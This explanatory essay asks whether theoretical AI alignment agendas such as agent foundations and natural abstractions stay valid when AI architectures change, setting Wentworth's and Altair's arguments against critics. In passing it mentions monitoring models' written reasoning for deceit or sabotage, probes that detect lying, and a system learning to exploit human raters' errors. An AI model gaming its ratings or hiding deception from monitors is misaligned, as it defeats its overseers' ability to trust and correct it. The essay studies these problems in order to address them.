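# Are theoretical AI alignment agendas independent of architecture?

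## The four agendas and what "architecture" means

AI alignment is research on making AI systems do what their developers and users intend, even as the systems grow more capable. Most alignment researchers now work on language models, which are neural networks that developers train to predict text and other data and then adjust with further training. A much smaller group uses mathematics and philosophy to study agents, concepts, proofs and choices in general, without specifying a particular kind of AI. Its members often say that their results will still hold when engineers build AI differently. Critics reply that the results hold across such changes only because they contain nothing usable about real systems.

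If a laboratory replaced the transformer, the network design behind nearly all of today's language models, some safety methods might stop working at once. At present, developers can look for signs of deceit or sabotage in the intermediate steps that a model writes in ordinary language before it answers. Tomek Korbak of OpenAI described this as a temporary opportunity that the transformer creates, in a talk covered in FAR.AI's account of the *San Diego Alignment Workshop 2025*. If the new design kept its reasoning in long lists of numbers, developers would have no such steps to read. Other methods would have to be redone. For example, researchers would need to train new probes, which are small classifiers that detect things like lying from a network's internal activity. A theorem about any agent with consistent preferences would still hold, because it doesn't depend on the transformer. It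 would remain an open question whether anyone could apply that theorem to the new system, as it already is for transformers.

### Four things that can change

People in this debate use "architecture" to mean a system's internal structure together with its learning algorithm, though machine-learning engineers often mean the structure alone. People also tend to confuse changes in architecture with two larger changes. One is a change of paradigm, which here means whether the system starts out as a pre-trained language model. The other is a change of substrate, the physical machinery that does the computing.

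| What changes | Example | Work that depends on it |
|---|---|---|
| Network structure | A design that reasons in internal vectors replaces the transformer | Reading a model's written reasoning |
| Learning algorithm | Another rule for adjusting the network replaces gradient descent, which changes it in small steps that reduce its error | Predictions of which solution gradient descent will find |
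| Paradigm | The system learns from acting in an environment, with no pre-training on text | Methods that draw on what a model picked up from human writing |
| Substrate | Brain-like chips replace today's graphics processors | Possibly, probes and other tools that read or edit internal activity |

These changes can happen separately. A lab can drop the transformer and still pre-train on text, or keep the transformer and train it from the start by trial and error.

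The learning algorithm matters in its own right because training data never fully determine what a network learns. Infinitely many functions fit the same data but differ on new inputs. *Learning Theory*, a page of mathematical problems that the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) wants researchers to solve, explains that the function a network learns depends on the optimiser, the network's structure, the order of the training material and several other choices. Two labs could train the same network with different optimisers and get systems that behave alike in testing but differently in use.

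Claims of independence are misunderstood when the speaker has one of these changes in mind and the listener another. *Look For Principles Which Will Carry Over To The Next Paradigm*, by the alignment theorist John Wentworth, is about changes of paradigm. His example is Emmy Noether's 1918 theorem that each symmetry of the laws of physics implies a conserved quantity. Her proof covered only classical physics and did not carry over to quantum mechanics, but the principle did. Finding principles that carry over is a weaker goal than finding theorems that stay true word for word, but arguably a more useful one.

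A small line of work called High-Actuation Spaces is about substrate. According to Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety 2025*, it starts from the premise that tools for inspecting networks assume linear algebra on graphics processors and will not transfer to other hardware, such as neuromorphic chips. The researchers therefore want to infer a system's goals from a graph of its purposes that abstracts away from the hardware. They aim to use category theory, a very general branch of mathematics, to guarantee that this abstraction is valid, but they have not yet done so.

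### The agendas

Agent foundations is the attempt to define agents, goals and optimisation mathematically. The typical results are the coherence theorems, which say that an agent whose choices meet certain consistency conditions behaves as if it maximised expected utility. Alex Altair, who runs the small research group Dovetail, compares the hoped-for theory to Newton's *Principia* in *My research agenda in agent foundations* (2023). One of his questions is what it means for a process to steer the world into a smaller set of possible states, which is roughly how he understands optimisation. Another is how to tell whether a machine-learning system is, or contains, an agent. Altair wants proofs in order to understand how systems behave, not to produce a provably safe AI. He uses possible applications to machine learning as a constraint on his work, but he leaves theorems about transformers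 to others, partly because far more people already work on those. Other active researchers include Abram Demski, formerly of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), and Vanessa Kosoy, whose learning-theoretic agenda is to develop one mathematical theory of agents that covers both humans and AI systems and defines what it means for two of them to be aligned.

Researchers on natural abstractions study whether different minds, learning about the same world, come to use the same concepts. If they do, people have some hope of finding their own concepts inside a machine and using them to set its goals. The central result, by Wentworth and David Lorell, is about natural latents and gives conditions under which one mind's summary of the world translates into another's. These two remain the agenda's main authors, in a group of perhaps ten people at most. Alfred Harwood disputes the premise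 in "Abstractions are not Natural", a November 2024 essay listed in LessWrong's index of posts on *Agent Foundations*.

Decision theory studies what it is rational to choose. Alignment researchers care most about cases in which others can predict the chooser. AI systems are an obvious example, since anyone with a copy of the program can run it in advance. A typical result concerns the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by betraying the other, whatever the other does. Two programs that can read each other's code can provably cooperate in this game, even if they play only once. The agenda's boundaries are not clearly defined. Arb Research counts it as part of agent foundations and gives it no entry of its own. Altair calls functional decision theory a core topic of the field. In that theory, an agent chooses as though it were fixing the output of a procedure that its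 copies also run. He then sets the topic aside because MIRI had already covered it and it never much interested him. Cole Wyeth and Ashe Vazquez Nuñez have both published on decision theory since the middle of 2025. Vincent Conitzer's academic group encounters the same questions in its work on alignment among several AI agents.

Researchers working on formal guarantees try to prove that a system meets a stated specification under stated assumptions, or to prove a bound on the probability that it does. One such result is that under prover-estimator debate, a training scheme in which AI systems argue before a judge, a property such as honesty will hold in all but a small fraction ε of cases. UK AISI acknowledges that a proof about the equilibrium of a game offers protection only if training gets close enough to that equilibrium, and that in a high-stakes setting a single case from the remaining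 fraction could do the damage. UK AISI works on such proofs itself and supports others through its Alignment Project. The Alignment Research Center, with about four people, tries to formalise explanations of what a given neural network does. ARIA, a British state research funder, backs guaranteed safe AI, in which a system's outputs come with a quantitative guarantee that they meet a formal safety specification.

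Researchers in agent foundations claim the widest independence from architecture. Their theorems cover anything that meets the definition of an agent, so in principle they hold after any change, including a change of substrate. The natural-abstractions claim attributes agreement between learners to the world they observe. It therefore predicts that this agreement will persist across network structures and learning algorithms, and between machines and people, as long as the learners observe much the same things. Decision theory, as a standard of rational choice, doesn't refer to any particular system. Whether a given system will choose that way is a separate question, and the answer depends on the learning algorithm. The independence of a formal guarantee depends on what is proved. A proof about a finished piece of code holds whatever sort of AI wrote the code, but a proof that a training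 scheme produces honesty depends on the learning algorithm reaching the point that the proof describes.

### Prosaic alignment

Researchers in prosaic alignment, by contrast, work with current machine-learning methods and expect advanced AI to come from them. The term dates from 2016, when it was a conjecture that developers might reach human-level AI without any new idea about how intelligence works. The argument for studying this conjecture was that researchers could already describe roughly what such a system would look like. Today the approach includes training models on human ratings of their answers, testing them for deception, monitoring their written reasoning and analyzing their internal activity.

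Prosaic alignment depends less on the transformer than its opponents sometimes suggest. It assumes learned systems broadly like today's, but not a particular network structure. Training on human ratings, for example, can be applied to any network that can learn from them, so a lab that changed its network structure could keep using it. If only the network structure changes, then, theorists are not the only ones whose results can carry over.

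Theoretical and prosaic work also overlap, because research can use theoretical methods on prosaic targets. UK AISI, for example, asks for learning-theoretic guarantees about agents that can run on the largest current hardware. It wants proofs to apply to those agents rather than to stand-ins such as Solomonoff inductors, which are idealised predictors that weigh every computable hypothesis and that no computer can run.

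### How the field came to look as it does

Much of the theory is older than the dominance of deep learning. MIRI is the nonprofit most closely associated with it. Its *2024 Mission and Strategy Update*, published that January, dates MIRI's turn to the alignment problem to about 2003 and its focus on agent foundations to 2013. From 2017 to 2020, MIRI put its main effort into new, more engineering-heavy research directions. At the end of 2020 Nate Soares, then its leader, wrote that this push had "largely failed". He was describing this later programme, although critics of theory sometimes count his verdict against agent foundations.

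In 2023 MIRI put policy and communications ahead of research, mainly because it had become less hopeful that anyone would find a technical solution in time, and because politicians and the public had proved more willing to listen than it expected. Some of its staff were also more impressed by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 than they had expected to be, and came to think it more likely that dangerous AI needs few further algorithmic advances. Little in this bears on whether theorems carry over from one architecture to another. MIRI did say that alignment research, including its own, had made little progress compared with what the problem requires, which is a separate problem for the theoretical agendas. One contributor dissented in a note to the update, arguing that research was MIRI's greater comparative advantage in the medium to long term and that its experience in agent foundations could help regulators.

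MIRI continued some technical work. MIRI's *April 2024 Newsletter* (2024) mentions continuing support for various research programmes. Demski announced his departure in August 2024, and in December a member of MIRI's communications staff wrote, in an Effective Altruism Forum thread started by Roko, that MIRI still did some alignment research, "though much less than before".

Meanwhile the rest of the field grew quickly, mostly around language models. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* puts technical AI safety at about 300 full-time staff in 2022 and 620 in September 2025. It lists three active agent foundations groups: Dovetail with five people, Kosoy's CORAL with two and Orthogonal with one. Goodfire, a company founded in 2024 to study the insides of neural networks, has 29. These are one person's estimates, and they miss people who belong to no safety organisation, such as Wentworth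 and Lorell. Arb Research estimates that more than 500 people work on the iterative adjustment of current models alone. Arb must have counted differently, since the growth analysis lists only 15 safety staff at OpenAI and 40 at Anthropic. On either estimate, agent foundations is a very small part of the field.

Theoretical alignment research is still active. Udell, Gietelink Oldenziel and colleagues (2025), in *Announcing: Agent Foundations 2026 at CMU*, invited applications for a five-day conference at Carnegie Mellon University in March 2026, the third in its series, with about 35 places. Dovetail took applications for a fellowship in August 2025, and Kosoy offered mentorships in January 2026. Kosoy's agenda has received funding from ARIA, UK AISI, the Survival and Flourishing Fund and Coefficient Giving, a large philanthropic funder until recently called Open Philanthropy. That funder's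 main call for technical proposals emphasises language models. Open Philanthropy's *TAIS RFP Research Areas* (2025) describes 21 areas and opens with jailbreaks and unintended misbehaviour in language models, which it marks as a favourite.

That emphasis makes sense if the systems that matter most will descend from today's most capable systems, which are language models. Researchers disagree about whether those future systems will be language models too. Stephen Byrnes, for example, works on the safety of brain-like AI and expects its learning algorithm to be a version of reinforcement learning (learning by trial, error and reward) that nobody has invented yet. If he is right, many results about language models will need redoing, and it will matter a good deal which theoretical results still hold.

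## The case that theory outlasts changes of architecture

Theorists who expect their work to outlast language models make three arguments, which people often confuse. John Wentworth argues that some principles still hold when the mathematics under them changes. He argues separately that some problems will block progress whatever kind of AI engineers build. Alex Altair argues that agency is like computation, because its nature doesn't depend on the machine. Wentworth also criticizes other researchers' work, arguing that only work that survives a change of paradigm can matter, because he thinks the paradigm is sure to change before anyone builds superintelligence (AI far more capable than people at nearly everything).

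### Principles that survive new foundations

Wentworth's example of lasting work is Noether's theorem. In classical physics, a moving system follows a path that usually minimises a quantity called the action. Noether proved in 1918 that if some shift, such as moving everything a metre to the left, leaves the action unchanged, some quantity stays constant as the system moves. For shifts in position that quantity is momentum, and for shifts in time it is energy.

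In quantum mechanics a system has no single path, so Noether's proof no longer applied. The link between symmetry and conservation still held, and it became easier to prove. Physicists now represent energy by an operator H (roughly, a matrix) and the conserved quantity by another operator Q. The average value of Q changes at a rate proportional to the average of HQ − QH, and that difference is zero exactly when the symmetry belonging to Q leaves H unchanged. In *Look For Principles Which Will Carry Over To The Next Paradigm*, Wentworth hopes to find principles about minds that carry over in the same way, with new definitions and proofs.

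One of Wentworth's own candidates for a lasting principle is the Telephone Theorem, which states that over a long enough distance, information either disappears completely or survives almost perfectly. He proved it using probability, information theory and causal models, and he knows that this framework is too narrow. For example, it takes all of logic for granted, so it can't describe mathematical abstractions such as addition. He expects its definitions of "information" and "distance" to be replaced, but some version of the theorem to remain. He doesn't try to jump straight to a better framework because knowing where the present one fails leaves too many possible replacements, and established principles narrow the search. He gives the example of Einstein, who mostly had to reinterpret equations already known from electrodynamics.

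The history of Noether's theorem gives this last point less support than Wentworth suggests. He writes that her theorem and principles like it helped physicists find quantum mechanics. But according to *Emmy Noether and Her Theorems*, Yvette Kosmann-Schwarzbach, who wrote a detailed study of Noether's paper, has shown that it attracted little attention for decades, including the 1920s, when quantum mechanics took shape. Conservation laws surely did guide physicists, but they knew those laws before Noether explained them. Her theorem is good evidence that a principle can outlive its proof, but not that collecting such principles helps people find the next framework sooner.

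Wentworth's argument also depends on the next paradigm arriving fairly soon, since otherwise researchers could work within the present one and worry later. In 2022 he estimated that it was less than five years away. The previous ten years had brought image classifiers, then image generators, then transformers and language models. He had seen similar turnover in startups, which had about two years to show results and replaced most of their code within one year. Their knowledge about their users typically lasted, and sometimes a well-designed software library did too.

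His five-year window ends in 2027, and the leading systems are still language models, nearly all of them transformers. If a new paradigm means abandoning pre-trained language models, he was probably too early. But he used the word more loosely, since the shifts he listed all kept deep networks and gradient descent. Anyone who had learned something true about gradient descent at the start could have kept using it throughout. In that looser sense, it is harder to say whether he was wrong, and less clear how much earlier work a new paradigm makes useless.

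Wentworth's example of destroyed work is the interpretability research of Chris Olah's team, which studies what happens inside neural networks. The team had done impressive work on image networks and then, in his words, restarted from "roughly square zero" on transformers. He expected the next change of architecture to send it back there. He was judging the restart from outside and very early, since Anthropic's *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* had appeared only in late December 2021. He allowed that some skills had presumably transferred. The team itself had found that many details of the transformer called for a rather different approach. Researchers have since gathered evidence on whether its findings transfer between networks.

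Wentworth advised Olah to look for principles or tools that work on both image and text models, and on older convolutional networks as well as transformers. A researcher could follow this advice through experiment alone, by finding the same pattern in two very different networks. Wentworth's argument therefore supports general work over narrow work, but not necessarily theory over experiment.

Wentworth admits that he mostly trusts his instincts to predict which principles will last, and he names simplicity and generality as the main signs. But his own essay includes a counterexample in Galilean relativity, the assumption that velocities add. It was about as simple and general as a principle can be, and physicists had to drop it after Einstein. Simplicity and generality may well improve a principle's chances, but we can't estimate by how much from a handful of famous principles that survived.

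### Problems that block every route

Wentworth also recommends looking for a "robust bottleneck", a subproblem that stands in the way on many different plans. *Plans Are Predictions, Not Optimization Targets* (2022) gives the example of someone in 1940 who wants to build a solid-state amplifier, the device that became the transistor. Nobody yet knew how to make one, so any detailed plan would probably fail. Wentworth would instead make sure he could build prototypes quickly from odd materials, and look for ways to see the fields and charges inside them. That work might have revealed that very pure silicon was crucial.

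He infers that the more assumptions a bottleneck holds under, the more likely it is to hold under assumptions nobody has thought of yet, such as those a new AI architecture would bring.

Wentworth thinks the bottleneck in alignment is understanding abstraction, meaning which concepts different minds will share and how they will represent them. In *The Plan − 2023 Version* (2023), he considers three quite different routes to aligned AI and finds this problem in each.

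One route is interpretability, in which researchers would read an AI's concepts from its internals and use them to set its goal. They usually pick a unit to study, such as a neuron or a direction in the network's activity, and find that it responds to several unrelated things. Wentworth thinks this happens because they choose units that are easy to measure instead of discovering the ones the network actually uses. Researchers would also need an accurate account of the human concepts they want to translate into the AI's.

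Another argument comes from embedded agency, the theory of agents that are part of the world they act on. Most of the difficulty in defining a thing that reliably copies itself, as a bacterium does, is in saying what counts as a copy. A similar problem arises when someone plants a tree and wants it to be healthy, not just to believe that it is. "The tree" is a concept in that person's head, and a theorist needs a general way to connect the concept to something outside the head.

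The last route is metaphilosophy, the study of how to do philosophy better. Some researchers think alignment depends on it because people are bad at working out what they want. Wentworth guesses that 60 to 80% of philosophy is finding precise definitions for intuitive concepts, which is again a problem of abstraction.

Generalizing from these three routes to ones nobody has imagined is a statistical inference. Suppose the three were drawn at random from all the workable routes, and we started with no idea what share of routes the problem blocks. If we then found the problem on all three, Laplace's rule of succession would give a four in five chance of finding it on the next. Wentworth doesn't offer this figure, but his inference has to rest on some reasoning of this kind, which works only if the imagined routes are a fair sample.

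There are reasons to doubt that they are. One person, Wentworth, picked all three after he had already made abstraction his main subject. He also rejected several routes that much of the field is pursuing, including training on human ratings, fixing problems as they appear, and having AI systems do the alignment research. In *The Plan − 2025 Update* (2025), he writes that understanding abstraction does not seem to be a bottleneck for the ideas he rejects. So abstraction blocks nearly every route on his list partly because he excluded the routes it doesn't block.

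He crosses them off for two reasons. Human raters make systematic errors, so a system that learned to earn high ratings would also learn to exploit those errors. And developers can't fix a problem they never notice, however many attempts they make. Wentworth had earlier given about a 10% chance that rewarding good behaviour and fixing problems along the way would be enough. Someone who put that chance at 50% would think abstraction much less of a bottleneck. The argument depends heavily on this judgment about prosaic alignment, which has little to do with whether architectures change.

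Wentworth offers some evidence that he has found a real bottleneck. If he has, people who start from other agendas should run into it too, and in 2022 he reported that Paul Christiano and Scott Garrabrant, two prominent alignment theorists, had done so over the previous year. This gives his claim some support, though all three belonged to one small field and read each other's work. He had also come to think that corrigibility, meaning that an AI lets people correct it, was probably a better alignment target than human values, yet his research priorities had barely changed. Abstraction remained a priority despite the new target, but a new kind of AI would be a bigger change.

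A well-chosen bottleneck will recur when the architecture changes, but its solution may not carry over. For example, a method that finds concepts in one type of network could be useless in another, even if researchers need such a method for both. Wentworth therefore wants a theorem showing that, in every system shaped by training or evolution, certain internal structures come to match natural abstractions in the system's surroundings.

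Wentworth has approached this theorem in two ways. He studies physical systems to see why some summaries, such as the temperature and volume of a gas, suit any observer. He also wants to train networks of different designs and compare what they represent. At the end of 2025 he still called this second line of work wide open. He thinks natural latents help identify the information that matters at a distance, but do much less to show how a mind would represent it.

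### Agency compared with computation

In an August 2025 essay also called *Agent Foundations*, subtitled "not really math, not really science", Altair explains why he is baffled when people sometimes ask what experiments he plans to run. He wants to understand agents in the real world, but he thinks that what makes something an agent doesn't depend on what it is made of. His main comparison is with the theory of computation.

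In 1936 Alan Turing described an idealised machine that reads and writes symbols on a tape by following a finite table of rules. He used it to show that some questions have no general mechanical answer. The best-known example is that no program can determine, for every possible program, whether it will eventually stop. The proof applies equally to computers built from valves and computers built from transistors. Altair argues that once people had a good definition of computation, they could answer important questions about it without checking against reality. They invented programming languages that could express any computation before they had machines that could run them, and they worked out much of the theory of quantum computing before anyone had a quantum computer.

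Altair doesn't think pure thought is enough. Archimedes, he says, could not have discovered Turing's theory, because nothing in his life would have suggested a computing machine. People in Charles Babbage's time, a century before Turing, could have discovered it if they had needed to. Altair believes that today's researchers have plenty of experience with agents and know the basic laws, which are the mathematics of computation and the learning algorithms that people wrote, but haven't worked out what follows from them. For instance, they can't yet say what fraction of AI systems will undergo instrumental convergence, in which systems with very different goals all seek things like power and resources. Altair sees no use in studying this on current models, because in his view they don't yet show it. Powerful agents would, but they don't exist, and building one to experiment on would be too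 dangerous.

Altair wrote in his essay that Turing wanted to help people build better computers. Commenters pointed out that Turing was in fact working on a question in pure mathematics, Hilbert's *Entscheidungsproblem*, which asks whether a mechanical procedure could settle every statement of formal logic. The correction partly supports Altair's case, since Turing evidently needed no machine to experiment on. But it also weakens his case, because Turing's theory turned out to be useful for a purpose he hadn't intended, while Altair needs a theory that serves one chosen purpose, and soon enough to matter.

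A larger difference is that Turing's successors could ignore hardware because they already had his definition of computation. Altair acknowledges that agent foundations researchers are still unsure what agency is in the abstract and which mathematical objects describe it. They are in the position of people before 1936, who still had to compare proposed definitions with examples. Critics also point out that computation could be unusually easy to formalise, so these researchers may have less success than Turing.

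Altair accepted some of this in his replies. By "experiments" he meant things like running code on neural networks, not every kind of contact with reality. He said that he worries constantly about whether his assumptions match the world, and that he will look for concrete applications once he has a theory that makes strong claims. After a little over three years he didn't have one, and he thought he might need a few more years. He also wants his theory to make testable predictions about current and near-future systems. That is in slight tension with his claim that current models don't show the phenomenon, because to be testable on them, his theory would have to predict something about systems that are only partly agents, or about what keeps them from being agents.

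### If the paradigm is certain to change

In *So You Want To Make Marginal Progress*, Wentworth describes seven friends planning a drive from San Francisco to Los Angeles. Before Alice has worked out the main road, one friend plans a stretch along the coast and another finds a petrol station there. Both efforts are wasted when Alice chooses the inland highway. The friend who buys snacks still helps, as does the one who notices that only two easy passes lead through the mountains north of Los Angeles and plans the final stretch from each. Wentworth concludes that work on a side problem will most likely be "completely worthless" unless it fits whatever solution others find to the main one.

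In the comments, Wentworth calls it "extremely obvious" that AI will go through a paradigm shift before superintelligence. He doubts that a vastly superhuman system would run on neural networks or use human language internally, and he has trouble thinking of any current alignment technique that would plausibly work on it. If he is right, only work that survives the shift can directly help to align such a system.

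Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, replied that people may not need to get that far themselves. They could hand over all technical and strategic work to AI systems good enough to replace them, possibly before any change of paradigm. Today's methods would then need to work only on those systems. He thought careful use of current methods might cut the risk of handing over to superintelligence to perhaps 25%, possibly lower. Wentworth answered that a safe handover already requires people to solve the hard part. They would have to tell sound research from research that merely looks sound, and ensure that each generation of AI builds aligned successors.

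Greenblatt also distinguished what will probably happen from what must happen, because developers could deliberately keep scaling up deep learning so that their safety tools continued to work, even if another method would be more competitive. Wentworth granted that someone could try this, but thought it very unlikely. Given that concession, the change of paradigm is not certain, and predicting it requires forecasting both the technology and what developers will choose.

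If the change is only likely, narrow work can still be a good bet. Another commenter on *So You Want To Make Marginal Progress* suggested that a friend who was 65% sure of Alice's route could reasonably plan for that route alone. Suppose narrow work has value *n* if the guess is right and none if it is wrong, while general work has value *g* either way. At 65% confidence, narrow work is the better bet if 0.65*n* > *g*, so *n* must be more than about 1.5 times *g*. At 10% confidence, *n* must be more than ten times *g*. Wentworth agreed about the 65% case but said the hard case is when nobody even knows what the options are. Much of his dispute with prosaic researchers is about which case applies to alignment.

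Theory also has to be finished in time to be useful. Wentworth wrote in *The Plan − 2023 Version* that he would change strategy only if about 18 to 24 months remained, which he thought was enough time to put something together from the best understanding available. Until then, he considers theory the faster approach. He says an engineer in 1600 who wanted to build a mile-high tower as soon as possible should have tested materials and studied how structures bear loads, rather than built one slightly taller building after another.

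The argument from necessity does not show that theory will survive, since someone could accept it in full and still conclude that no present work will. In Wentworth's story, the friend could plan for both passes because she had a map and could see where the mountains were. Theorists need comparable knowledge of what every future AI will have to deal with, and they have to rely on one of the other three arguments to get it.

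### Where the arguments differ

Suppose a laboratory replaces the transformer with a quite new architecture. The Noether example suggests that theorists would have to rewrite their proofs but could keep their principles. The bottleneck argument suggests that they would face the same questions again, perhaps without their old answers. If Altair is right, theorems about agents will hold unchanged, provided that the definition of an agent was good and the new system fits it.

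Different events would therefore count against each argument. If engineers aligned the new system without anyone understanding its concepts, Wentworth would have been wrong about the bottleneck, but Altair's theorems would still be true. If researchers found that the new system shared none of the old one's principles, even in altered form, that would count against the hope Wentworth draws from Noether, but it would not show that he had picked the wrong problem.

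Wentworth and Altair also treat evidence differently. Wentworth and Lorell have tested their ideas on the Game of Life (a simple grid simulation), on a standard physical model of magnets and, as *The Plan − 2023 Version* reports, on an image-generating network. Wentworth expects to learn from existing networks, and a newly trained one could prove him wrong about which concepts networks share. No network could refute Altair's theorems, though they might not apply to every network.

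## The objection that theory survives only by touching no real system

Critics consider it a weakness that no network could refute Altair's theorems. In the longest reply to *Agent Foundations*, an anonymous critic from outside AI safety complains that theories of agency "supposedly apply independently of the particular architecture" because theorists have assumed away the details that would show whether the theories are right. The critic expects such theories to underfit, that is, to be too simple to capture what they describe.

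The reply combines four objections that need different answers. One is that if a theory fits every possible system, it predicts nothing about any one of them. That is a claim about logic, and anyone can check it by working out what a theorem rules out. The other three are claims about evidence. Theorists haven't tested their ideas on the agents that already exist. The famous cases of abstract mathematics that proved useful are a biased sample. And computation, Altair's model of a successful theory, may be unusual in having such a clean definition. A theorist could show that a theorem rules something out and still have no evidence that it describes any AI system.

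### What reviewers made of MIRI's work

Similar doubts appeared in 2016, when Open Philanthropy was deciding how much to give MIRI. At Open Philanthropy's request, MIRI sent five recent results it considered particularly noteworthy. Four were about logical uncertainty, the problem of giving sensible probabilities to mathematical statements that would take too long to prove or disprove. The fifth was about reflection, or how a program can reason reliably about programs like itself. The reviewers were seven computer science professors, a graduate student and four technical advisers: Paul Christiano, Jacob Steinhardt, Dario Amodei and Chris Olah, whose interpretability work Wentworth later criticized. Daniel Dewey, a programme officer, also spent about 100 hours trying to understand MIRI's agenda.

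Most reviewers found the work technically nontrivial but unimpressive. The advisers thought an intelligent, unsupervised graduate student might have produced about as much in one to three years. They strongly agreed that the work was especially unlikely to help if deep learning led within 20 years to transformative AI (AI that changes society about as much as the industrial revolution did). Open Philanthropy gave $500,000 rather than $1.5 million a year for two years. It gave that much partly because it was unsure of its own assessment. Christiano, the adviser who had thought about these problems longest, tended to be the most optimistic about MIRI.

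MIRI had predicted that reviewers would probably be unimpressed whether or not it had made real progress. If MIRI was right, their low opinion is weak evidence that it made little progress. Their reasons are more informative, and Open Philanthropy's *Anonymized Reviews of Three Recent Papers from MIRI’s Agent Foundations Research Agenda* (2016) gives them for three of the five results.

The best-received paper, by Benja Fallenstein and Ramana Kumar, was about reflection. Suppose a program will install a new version of itself only after checking a proof that the new version is safe. Gödel showed that a consistent, sufficiently strong logical system can't prove its own consistency, so the program can't just trust every proof in its own logic. Fallenstein and Kumar's method lets a program approve *n* successive updates if it assumes that *n* very large infinite sets exist. It uses up one assumption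 at each update. An outside reviewer guessed that about 20 people in the world had the background to start such a project. But both advisers who reviewed the paper doubted that practical AI systems would ever face this problem. One expected such systems to reason mainly by rules of thumb, and thought the work would matter only if AI turned out very different from what the field was then building.

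These advisers thought the paper applied only to one unlikely kind of AI, a system that reasons by proving theorems. The anonymous critic makes nearly the opposite complaint about agent foundations, that its theories apply to everything. Each complaint may be fair to some of the work, but they can't both be true of the same theorem.

In *Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project’s Anonymized Reviews*, Soares (2016) replied that the systems MIRI had in mind didn't need to resemble theorem-provers any more than people do. He agreed that advanced AI would almost certainly not be based on logic. MIRI used logic because it was the main tool mathematicians had for stating claims such as "this program outputs 7".

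He also thought that basic research could change which kind of AI arrived first, perhaps by as much as the shift from expert systems (programs built from hand-written rules) to deep learning. A theory with that purpose doesn't have to apply across architectures, because it is meant to change which one developers use. Ten years later, developers still build the leading systems with deep learning. Theorists who want their work to matter for these systems now have to show that it fits designs other people chose for other reasons.

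### Theorems that cover everything

Any system maximises *some* utility function, because we can define one that gives the highest score to whatever the system happens to do. A theorem about agents therefore rules nothing out if it proves only that they maximise some utility function, without restricting what that function can depend on.

*Inductive Coherence*, by Scott Garrabrant and three colleagues, is a less obvious case from the reviews. It is about programs that estimate how likely mathematical statements are to be true, revising their estimates in stages, with more computation allowed at later stages. The paper defines a property that requires these estimates to converge to probabilities that respect the logical relations between statements, and it gives an algorithm that has this property.

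But the property concerns only what happens in the limit. Someone could replace the program's estimates at the first million stages with nonsense, and the program would still have the property. One adviser to Open Philanthropy pointed out that such a program could assign certainty to something it hadn't proved, as long as more computing would correct the error. So someone who has to act on the program's answer next week can't use the guarantee to judge whether that answer is reliable.

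An outside reviewer noted that the algorithm's running time was also double-exponential. If stage *n* takes 2 to the power of 2ⁿ steps, stage 5 takes about four billion steps and stage 6 about 18 billion billion. The reviewer strongly suspected that no program could work out how close a given estimate was to its final value.

Soares replied that MIRI wasn't looking for practical algorithms. Solomonoff induction, the standard ideal of inductive reasoning, can't be computed, so he counted an algorithm that was merely very slow as progress. He saw the paper as a simple model that helped fill basic gaps in the understanding of good reasoning. So he valued the paper for its ideas, not its guarantee. Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's co-founder, had taken a similar view before the reviews. He expected usable techniques to have very simple cores and wrote that "complicated aspects will not carry over to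 real AIs later". The adviser had also considered whether the paper's ideas might transfer, but doubted that they were deep enough.

But a general theory need not be empty. Turing's halting theorem covers every program, and it shows that no program can always determine whether another will stop. In a comment on *Agent Foundations*, aysja mentions another example, Landauer's limit. In 1961 the physicist Rolf Landauer argued that any device that erases one bit of information must release at least *kT* ln 2 of heat, where *T* is the temperature and *k* is Boltzmann's constant. At room temperature the limit is about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules, whether the device uses valves, transistors or molecules, and one reliable measurement below that would refute it.

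Landauer's limit is still of little use to most chip designers, because their chips release thousands of times more heat than the minimum it sets. A general result can therefore have real content and yet be too weak to guide design.

Soares suggested another way an idealised result could apply to real systems. If a system's rules of thumb approximate a method that can't work, he argued, the approximation probably won't work well either. This is a plausible warning, but not a safe inference. By Gödel's theorem, a logical system can't fully trust itself, yet Fallenstein and Kumar found a limited form of self-trust that may be enough for some purposes. Soares himself observed that people more or less trust themselves most of the time.

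Critics therefore have to make the charge of emptiness against each theorem separately. A theorist can answer it without an experiment, by describing a possible system that the theorem rules out, or a behaviour that it rules out within a stated time. The charge succeeds against the guarantee in *Inductive Coherence*, at least for anyone who needs the guarantee to hold by a deadline, but the ideas behind it may still be useful.

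### Agents that already exist

The anonymous critic points out that theorists can already test their theories on people and language models. People are generally intelligent and act as agents at least some of the time, and language models are easy to experiment on. If a theory of agency has no implications for either, the critic sees no reason to trust it about later systems. Soares has predicted that the first artificial minds will be "a terrible spaghetti-code mess", with no separate part that holds the goal. If he is right, a theory that doesn't apply to people because they are too messy wouldn't apply to those minds either.

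Altair's main answer is that powerful agents don't exist yet, and that current models don't show the behaviour he most wants to explain. The critic responds that nobody has found a room-temperature superconductor either, but scientists looking for one can at least check their theories on materials that superconduct when cold. A good theory of powerful agents should similarly have some implications for weak ones, even if only about what they lack. Altair's answer also becomes harder to defend as developers give their models longer tasks and less supervision.

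The critic also asks how far real systems behave as agents. People pursue some goals steadily and others hardly at all, and a useful theory would predict which goals they pursue steadily. Mathematicians can define the difference, but they need observations of people or models to find out which goals are which.

Nate Showell, another commenter, compared agent foundations to string theory. In his view, string theorists study energies that no experiment can reach and use known particles mainly to fit their models afterwards. He thought agent foundations researchers did the same with idealised superintelligence. Altair replied that he was aiming for a theory with testable predictions about current and near-future systems. Showell asked to see such predictions, and said that the field's persistent failure to connect its ideal models to real systems had made him doubt the models' relevance. Altair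 answered that most work in the field, including most of what Garrabrant, Demski and Wentworth do, doesn't rely on reasoning about idealised superintelligence.

Cole Wyeth offered a prediction of the kind Showell wanted. He had predicted that language models, with no further training, would do reasonably well at continuing the output of computer programs chosen at random, with shorter programs more likely to be chosen. Solomonoff induction is the ideal predictor for this task. Wyeth reported that language models apparently do perform reasonably well at it. He also mentioned Peter Bloem's finding that pre-training a model on similar artificial data improves its later predictions of text.

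Wyeth described the connection as very loose. The connection also concerns prediction, so it supports a theory of learning more than a theory of goals or choice. But it is the right kind of evidence to answer this objection, because he used an idealised theory to make a prediction about systems that nobody had designed to fit it. The objection still holds against theories of agency that have produced no such prediction, and Altair says his has not produced one yet.

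### The record of thought before experiment

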